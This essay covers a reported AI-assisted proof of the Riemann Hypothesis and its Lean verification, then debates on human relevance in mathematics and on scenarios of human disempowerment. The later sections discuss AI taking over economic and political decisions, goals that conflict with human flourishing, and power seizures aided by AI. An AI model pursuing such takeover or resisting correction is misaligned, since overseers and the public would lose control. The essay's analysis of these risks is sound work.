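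On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced in a four-page note that he had found a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis with Claude. He had been preparing for the problem since his student days. He started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a related result in an easier setting, which relies on a method from calculus with no direct equivalent for whole numbers. Alpöge replaced that method with a series of transformations, and Claude suggested how many to use, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*. He wrote that near the end Claude "far outpaced" him, and he admits that he hasn't mastered much of the mathematics involved.

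Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* quotes a news report in which the Cornell mathematician Steven Strogatz compared Alpöge to a skilful jockey on a very fast horse. Brian Conrey, a specialist on the hypothesis, told AFP he didn't think any human was about to find such a proof.

Claude's contribution was therefore large, but Alpöge's is harder to measure, because nobody has reported giving the same model the same problem without him. The closest comparison is the August attempt, when Claude failed after being given little more than a request to try. It succeeded after about six weeks of work with Alpöge. This suggests that his steering mattered, but Anthropic may have improved the model in between, and a single failure doesn't show that further attempts would have failed. Future models can't provide a clean test, because they will probably have been trained on the published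 proof.

Most of what we know about the division of labour also comes from Alpöge, who works for the company that makes Claude. Claude wrote the first draft of his timeline, and he warns that his summary of Claude's part "might make zero sense".

Alessandro Masullo may have been close to a proof without any AI. He had worked on the problem for almost 12 years, and the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil released Masullo's 900-page draft hours after Alpöge's announcement. Several readers have since found possible gaps in the draft, with help from AI, according to TechRadar's *Claude may have cracked a $1 million math problem*. If Masullo can repair them, Claude sped up the discovery rather than making it possible.

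### Checking that the theorem is the right one

Alpöge released his proof only as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for mathematical arguments. A small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the ones before. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* notes that the kernel applies fixed logical rules and that programmers have written independent versions of it, so this isn't one AI checking another's work.

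The kernel can't check whether the statement at the top of the file is the Riemann hypothesis. Small mistakes can change what a statement means. In Lean, for example, 3 − 5 equals 0 if both numbers are declared as natural numbers, because natural numbers can't be negative. A careless author might therefore misstate a famous conjecture and prove only the misstated version. An author can also assume the hard part of the proof instead of proving it.

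Somebody has to read the statement and the definitions behind it, which is far less work than reading the proof. If the statement were wrong, the 17 million lines would establish nothing anybody wanted to know, so this check could be valuable even if it took one person an afternoon. An AI could help compare the statement with the textbook version, but people who rely on that comparison would be trusting one machine to determine what another had proved.

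Experts checked the proof of the Riemann hypothesis within a day. On 21 November the Lean Focused Research Organization, which develops the Lean language, and the Mathlib Initiative, which supports Lean's main library of mathematics, certified the statement and the proof, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They ran several independent checkers on the proof.

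Four days later Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again using Claude, cut the proof to about 76,000 lines. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo and Andrew Sutherland of MIT have run successful checks on the shorter version. An error in the logic is now very unlikely. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, also requires publication in a peer-reviewed journal and two years of scrutiny.

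### A proof that nobody understands

Brian Conrad, who supervised Masullo's doctorate at Stanford, called it "frankly completely outrageous" that Alpöge had released a proof without fully understanding it. Others had begun to do something similar. In September, Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science, observed that authors were using Lean as a time-stamp, to claim a theorem before explaining it.

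A proof can be useful before anyone understands it. Mathematicians have proved many results on the condition that the Riemann hypothesis or its generalised version holds, and a correct proof of both removes that condition at once. However, most of them already believed the hypothesis and hoped a proof would reveal new methods, which they can't use without understanding them. This is why Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports doubts about how useful such proofs are.

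People have made quick progress on understanding this proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Rubinstein laid out the central argument in 15 steps. According to Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*, two longer reconstructions run to 1,155 and 1,687 pages, but AI did much of the work on them and nobody has independently reviewed either in full. On 2 December, Holtz's *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (2026) offered a short derivation for people to read, but it left one essential estimate unproved.

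AI helped with most of this as well. Rubinstein used three AI systems to write his account. Simplifying and explaining proofs may therefore not remain human work for long, even if people are still the ones who want the explanation.

### Klainerman's defence of mathematicians

Jacob Tsimerman, who had just won a Fields Medal, predicted in July that AI would be superhuman at mathematics within a few years, both at proving things and at proposing conjectures and definitions. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026), which appeared a few weeks before Alpöge's announcement, makes the strongest published case that mathematicians still matter. Klainerman, a mathematician, calls Tsimerman's prediction irresponsible and thinks it rests on the mistaken belief that the main purpose of mathematics is to prove theorems.

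Klainerman's best example is the quintic, or fifth-degree, equation. In the 1820s Niels Henrik Abel proved that no general formula using only arithmetic and roots can solve it. Évariste Galois then explained why by relating each equation to the symmetries of its solutions. Mathematicians have largely forgotten Abel's proof, but Galois's idea transformed algebra. Klainerman thinks AI has shown that it can do work like Abel's, but not like Galois's.

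He applies the same standard to OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution. He calls it technically impressive but so contrived that it teaches us little about real fluids. He would rather know whether fluids behave well in all but exceptional cases, which is still far beyond people and AI. This is a fair criticism of the choice of problem. Prize problems suit AI because people have already stated them precisely and developed many of the methods, so a system can solve them without being able to identify a better question.

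Klainerman's argument that AI won't learn to invent concepts is weaker. He asks what objective a machine could optimise to discover calculus or quantum mechanics. But nobody can write down such an objective for people either. Natural selection favoured ancestors who survived and had children, and some of their descendants discovered quantum mechanics anyway. A system trained on one goal can acquire abilities its designers never specified.

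Events have also moved faster than Klainerman expected. He described handing all theorem proving to AI as "a prospect still far from today's reality". That is still some way off, but within weeks Claude had done much of the work on the most famous open problem in mathematics. Keating's first impression was that the new proof, unlike the quasi-Riemann one, used completely different ideas. Experts will need time to decide whether any of them is a new concept in Klainerman's sense. If one is, and Claude rather than Alpöge came up with it, Klainerman's main distinction between people and machines will be hard to defend.

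The remaining argument is that the point of mathematics is human understanding. If so, AI can't take it over completely, because nobody can understand a theorem for you, just as nobody can get fit for you.

This may be a good reason to go on doing mathematics, but it doesn't refute the redundancy claim. A student who comes to understand Galois theory has gained something valuable without adding anything to what humanity knows. She contributes in the relevant sense only if her understanding leads to questions, concepts or proofs that AI wouldn't have produced as well without her. Klainerman believes human understanding will do this, and for now he is probably right. He uses AI in his research on black holes, and says its answers can be plausible but contain errors or miss the central difficulty until he questions them.

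He also worries about how the next generation will acquire such judgement. Doctoral students usually begin by working through and extending other people's results, which AI can now do for them. Some evidence from medicine suggests that such skills can fade. In a 2025 study at four Polish clinics, doctors who had become used to AI during colonoscopies found precancerous growths in 22% of examinations without it, down from 28% before its introduction. The study wasn't a randomised trial, so other changes at the clinics may explain part of the fall. But if relying on AI does weaken people's judgement, their marginal contribution could shrink even if AI doesn't improve.

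Mathematicians may also stop sharing ideas. Masullo avoided AI partly because he feared that a model might use his ideas without credit. Klainerman proposes an academic consortium that would give researchers powerful AI with enforceable confidentiality guarantees.

### Narayanan's case that AI will amplify people

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan is optimistic for different reasons. In his keynote at the International Conference on Machine Learning in Seoul, *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026), he argued that no laboratory breakthrough will suddenly put everyone out of work. Companies first have to turn a new capability into products, then people have to adopt them, and then organisations have to change how they work. The last stage takes decades. Factory owners, for example, gained little from electricity when they only replaced the steam engine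 with an electric motor. It took them about 40 years to learn to put power wherever they needed it and rearrange the factory around the assembly line.

The comparison with electric motors supports Narayanan's prediction that jobs won't vanish overnight, but it is weaker evidence on whether people will still improve the results. A hospital might take 20 years to reorganise, and for the last ten its doctors' input could make the AI's diagnoses slightly worse. AI might also help with the reorganisation, which electric motors couldn't do for factories. Narayanan partly allows for this, saying his framework holds unless something like recursive self-improvement breaks with the past.

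He also makes a practical argument. Someone who expects AI to replace people might try to get rich before their skills become worthless. If AI amplifies people instead, they will have wasted the best years for acquiring judgement, taste and skills that complement AI. But a student who spends eight years on a skill that AI then masters will have neither savings nor a use for the skill. Even skills that complement AI can lose their value. In chess, knowing how to work with an engine was valuable for only about a decade.

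Most intellectual work, however, can't be checked automatically the way a Lean proof or a chess game can. No program can verify a marketing plan or each step of a historian's argument. *Understanding AI* raises the possibility that models could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. Two case studies by Kirgis and colleagues suggest that AI also still has difficulty doing open-ended research well without people's judgement.

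## What becomes of human power and purpose if people are not needed

If people add nothing to production or knowledge, they will still need food, homes and legal protection. They will have to get these from companies and governments that no longer need anything from them. That could end in catastrophe even if no AI system ever disobeyed an order.

### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could permanently lose control of their civilisation without any AI rebelling. The argument has six steps:

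1. Economies, states and cultures currently give people much of what they want, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. People keep it that way partly through deliberate choices, such as voting and shopping, and partly because these systems can't run without human work and thought.
3. If AI does the work and the thinking, people lose influence of both kinds.
4. Companies and governments can already gain from things that harm people, and AI will help them do more of it.
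5. Trouble in one system spreads to the others. For example, a company that grows rich by replacing its staff can spend the money on lobbying.
6. If all these systems drift away from human interests together, people could end up unable to influence anything important, or even to feed themselves.

Businesses and governments serve people partly because they need people's work. Cafés sell coffee because customers have money, and most customers have money because an employer needs their work. Governments pay for schools partly because educated workers pay more tax. Governments also need soldiers and police officers, who may refuse to fire on a crowd that includes their relatives. It is hard to tell how much being needed protects people, because nobody has ever lived in a society that could do without human work.

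Even harmful ideas have needed people to spread them, which has limited ideas that leave themselves with few followers. The Shakers, an American religious sect, practise celibacy, and only a handful of them are left. Kulveit and colleagues worry that this limit would disappear if AI systems produced most culture and passed ideas among themselves. A destructive ideology could then keep spreading after it had ruined its human followers.

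People could lose power without anyone intending it. A company that insists on human managers may lose to a rival that doesn't, and armies may face the same pressure. The loss could also be hard to notice if people get richer while AI systems make more of the decisions and control more of the money, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, people can't afford necessities, perhaps because AI companies outbid them for land and energy.

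*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, argues that they all assume AI will progress without interruption. A long interruption would give people time to prepare, but it wouldn't restore any bargaining power they had already lost.

### A government that lives on AI revenue

Suppose a government raises 100 a year in tax, mostly from people's wages and spending. Automation then makes the economy much larger, and the government raises 1,000, nearly all of it from AI companies.

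| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Tax that depends on people working and spending | 85 | 30 |
| Tax from companies | 15 | 970 |
| Revenue lost if a tenth of the people stop working and spending | 8.5% | 0.3% |
| Revenue lost if a tenth of the companies leave | 1.5% | 9.7% |
| Cost of schools | 10 | 10 |
| Extra tax that the schools eventually bring in | 15 | 0 |

The government can now afford the schools far more easily, since they take 1% of its revenue instead of 10%, but it no longer gets anything back from them. It also has much more to fear from an unhappy data-centre owner than from a general strike.

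*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) compares such a government to an oil state. Political scientists call a country a rentier state if it lives mainly on income from a resource instead of taxing its citizens. Company taxes made up 11.5% of the average OECD government's revenue in 2022, according to the paper, while oil provides about 30% in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. Many resource-rich countries have grown slowly and left most of their people poor.

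Resource-rich autocracies don't all turn out alike. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned just over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had kept the same autocrat since the 1970s. Between 1971 and 2010, deaths of young children fell from 159 per 1,000 births to 9 in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea.

Drago and Laine cite Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who attribute the difference to the threat of revolt. Oman's sultan came to power during a rebellion, so he had good reason to win people over. Norway did better still, with a sovereign wealth fund now worth more than $300,000 per person, but it was a stable democracy with honest officials long before it found oil. Another study they cite found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not.

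Some political scientists doubt that oil does this damage. In 2011, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo compared countries with their own earlier history and found that growing reliance on oil and minerals didn't generally make them less democratic.

If the comparison holds, AI could be worse than oil. Oil runs out, which gives rulers a reason to develop other industries, and an oil state still needs people to run the wells, the ministries and the army. Advanced AI could replace them all, and it could also help a ruler detect a revolt before it starts. Countries might then be unable to get good public services the way Oman did. But an AI-funded state could be so rich that looking after everyone would cost it almost nothing, and much of the early revenue will probably go to established democracies such as the United States.

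### Seizing power with fewer people

Chan and colleagues describe a much faster way people could lose power. Courts, parliaments, companies and rival states can restrain one another only while none can vastly out-think and outmanoeuvre the rest. After an intelligence explosion, a state with a modest lead in military research might turn it into a decisive one and impose what Bostrom calls a singleton. Rivals who expected this might attack first. Within a country, a few people with secret access to the best AI could use it to persuade key officials to support them.

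In the longer run, anyone trying to seize power would need less cooperation from other people. When Soviet hardliners tried to take over from Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991, special forces commanders refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. If the hardliners had commanded robot soldiers that obeyed every order, the assault would have gone ahead.

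Chan and colleagues also give reasons why this might not happen. AI could become superhuman in fields such as mathematics long before it can do everything, which would leave more time to respond. Rivals may get the same technology, and better AI could make the world more stable wherever defence is easier than attack. The small gaps between the leading AI companies help stop any one of them from dominating the others, but they do little to protect a court or parliament that has no comparable system.

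### Whether rights would survive

Pensioners, young heirs and people with severe disabilities produce little or nothing today, yet they vote, own property and receive expensive care. So people can have rights without being useful. But these groups live among workers who are their children and neighbours, who expect to grow old themselves, and who can put pressure on a government that needs their labour. If no human labour were needed, workers could no longer use theirs to protect other people.

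Property may offer better protection, because the owners of AI companies also want courts to enforce contracts and would be alarmed if a government seized pensioners' shares. But governments have often taken one group's property while protecting everyone else's.

Owning property doesn't guarantee power either. Kulveit and colleagues cite an essay by Beren Millidge about England's landed aristocrats, who began the Industrial Revolution in a strong position and lost power to entrepreneurs. Many of them stayed rich, though, so this is better evidence for relative than for absolute disempowerment.

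Voters could also settle the rules in advance, as Norway had largely done before it found oil. They have the most leverage while employers and armies still need them, so it makes sense to start early. But courts need police to arrest a minister who ignores their rulings. If machines do the policing, enforcing the rules depends on how well the courts can control the machines.

Good rules may also leave a country poorer and weaker than rivals that lack them. Kulveit and colleagues therefore see limits on AI's influence mostly as stopgaps, and think they won't work well unless many countries adopt them.

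A third hope is that AI itself will defend human interests. Obedience alone wouldn't ensure this, because most AI would take orders from companies and governments. A trade union's AI negotiator might be as clever as the employer's, but the union would have no labour to withhold. AI could still replace some of the checks on power that automation removes. Engineers could build police robots that refuse unlawful orders. Kulveit and colleagues also suggest developing AI delegates that represent people's interests and keep up with machine decisions.

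If the most powerful AI systems cared about people in general, people might not need bargaining power. Of the three replies, this one depends least on human work being needed. But someone would have to build such systems and prevent their owners from changing them, and companies mostly sell AI that serves the paying customer.

### Income without wages

The simplest way to give everyone a claim on output is to tax AI companies and send people the money. Kulveit and colleagues warn that this moves the problem from the economy to the state, because people who once paid for their government would depend on it for income and lose power to it. Drago and Laine add that a country that taxes AI to pay for a basic income could fall behind countries that don't.

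Governments could instead give people a share of the capital. Alaska's oil fund has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982. In 2016 the governor cut the dividend roughly in half to save money, and the state's supreme court later upheld the cut. Shares that people own individually would be harder to take away, but poor owners might sell them too early, as many Russians did with their privatisation vouchers in the 1990s.

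Sam Altman suggested in 2024 that everyone might receive a share of a future model's compute, to use, sell or give away. The share would have to be a percentage of the total, because a fixed amount would matter less as companies built more compute.

A share of capital also shrinks unless its owner reinvests. Suppose the economy grows 30% a year and capital earns 35%. If a public fund pays out everything it earns, it stays the same size, and its share of the economy halves in under three years. To keep its share, it has to reinvest $30 of every $35 it earns and pay out only $5. People could live very well on that if the fund were large enough, but they would face constant pressure to spend more and let the fund's share shrink.

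In July 2026 more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, signed a statement about the economic effects of AI. Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham organised it, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026). The signatories warned that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years and could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, in far less time. They called for institutions that steer AI "in a direction that complements humans and benefits society", as quoted in Associated Press' *Hundreds of economists say ‘we must act now’ on AI’s economic impact* (2026).

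Within days the statement had nearly 2,000 signatories, from Paul Krugman on the left to Niall Ferguson on the right, according to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026). Such different people could agree more easily because the statement doesn't endorse any particular tax, transfer or ownership scheme.

Economists still disagree about how AI will affect employment. beSpacific's *We Must Act Now* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal survey from a month earlier, in which half of 16 leading economists expected AI to cause no net change in jobs and five expected net losses.

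Steering AI to complement people would keep companies and governments dependent on people, which directly addresses the second step of Kulveit and colleagues' argument. But this steering gets harder as AI improves. Once AI can do every job better and more cheaply, a company that keeps people in the process gives up output, and somebody has to pay for that loss.

### How economists model a loss of control

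Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, divide the future according to four questions. Will AI arrive that can do every economically valuable task better than people (with probability p₁)? If so, will it take over the important decisions (p₂)? If it does, will its goals conflict with human flourishing (p₃)? If they don't at first, will it be unable to correct them when circumstances change (p₄)? The probability of disaster is then

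p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

If all four probabilities are 50%, this comes to about 19%.

In this model, AI could take over without force, because companies and governments may hand it their decisions to avoid losing to faster rivals. Growiec and Prettner argue that explosive growth requires a takeover, since slow human decisions would hold back an otherwise automated economy. People would therefore have to choose between keeping control, with moderately faster growth, and risking disaster for a chance at extreme wealth.

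Growiec and Prettner then calculated how much risk of immediate extinction a planner acting for humanity should accept in exchange for growth of 30% a year instead of 1.75%. With a discount rate of 3% and what they consider realistic risk aversion, the acceptable risk is about 0.28%. With somewhat lower risk aversion, it is 45%.

The answers differ so much because of what the model assumes about getting richer. Let C be a person's consumption as a multiple of the minimum needed to survive. In the first case, the benefit from consumption is

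2(1 − 1/√C)

which can never exceed 2, however rich people become. In the second it is log C, which has no upper limit.

The 0.28% figure also depends on how well off people already are. Growiec and Prettner's results imply that C is now about 47,000, which gives people 99.5% of the maximum benefit, so further growth can add almost nothing. If C were 50, the same calculation would allow a risk of about 9%. Their case for spending more on AI safety doesn't depend on the exact number, but 0.28% is too sensitive to this assumption to serve as a safety standard.

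The model also doesn't measure how bad it would be for people to lose control but survive. Growiec and Prettner count permanent disempowerment as a disaster, and they list the loss of agency and purpose among the harms that could build up under AI rule. But welfare in their calculations depends only on consumption and survival, so calculated welfare would rise if people lost all their influence but became twice as rich.

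### Purpose in a solved world

In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) assumes that people avoid all these dangers and asks what they would do with themselves. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* contrasts this with most earlier utopias, in which people still face scarcity and illness but handle them better.

Bostrom calls the end of paid work **shallow redundancy**. He considers it the easier problem because people could learn to live well without jobs, as some leisured groups have. Some evidence for this comes from Germany, where a 2014 study by Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb found that long-term unemployed people became more satisfied with their lives when they reached retirement, though they had no more work than before. Some of the misery of unemployment apparently comes from failing to do what others expect, and nobody would expect people to work if there were no jobs.

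**Deep redundancy** also removes the practical reasons for what people do in their free time. Going to the gym keeps you fit, but a pill might do it better. Learning a language takes years, unless a machine can put it straight into your brain. A robot might even be more patient and skilful with children than their parents are. *Review of Nick Bostrom's Deep Utopia* (2024) calls this a "post-instrumental" society, which goes beyond the end of work and scarcity.

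Some good things would survive because their value never depended on being useful. People could still have pleasure, beauty and activities they like for their own sake. They could also set themselves artificial goals. A golfer could carry the ball to the hole by hand, but she accepts rules that make getting it there harder because she wants to play golf.

Bostrom also looks for purposes that people don't simply invent for themselves. According to Arena Magazine's *A Solved World*, these include making the universe more interesting, honouring the traditions of one's elders, and receiving the "gift of purpose" from a friend who needs you personally to do something. If your daughter wants you to sing at her wedding, a machine can't do it for you, however well it sings. Parenting may also keep some of its point, since a child can want a particular parent.

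Many reviewers of Bostrom's book wanted a clearer answer. Overcoming Bias' *Bostrom's Deep Utopia* quotes one who complained that the book surveys possible answers more than it tries to make specific predictions. Bayesian Investor's *Book review* (2024) also finds Bostrom fairly cautious about endorsing particular features of a utopia. Arena Magazine's reviewer objects that Bostrom never explores how anything other than humans would fare, which is an odd omission if digital minds might greatly outnumber people.

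A more serious weakness of artificial goals is that people can abandon them at any time without harm. In Bostrom's utopia, a golfer could use technology to make herself care deeply about her score, but she could just as easily make herself content without golf, and nothing about the game gives her a reason to prefer either. The gift of purpose is more convincing because it involves another person's wish, but it works only if that wish is sincere. If a friend invents a need just to keep you busy, meeting it is another artificial goal.

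Other critics doubt that all practical problems will ever be solved, since solving one has usually revealed several more. Even if AI handled every new problem, people might still disagree about what kind of world they wanted and how much of it to leave alone. If they kept the power to decide, their decisions would have practical consequences, so making them well would give people something to do that mattered. AI could advise them, but if it decided for them, they would lose that purpose along with their power.
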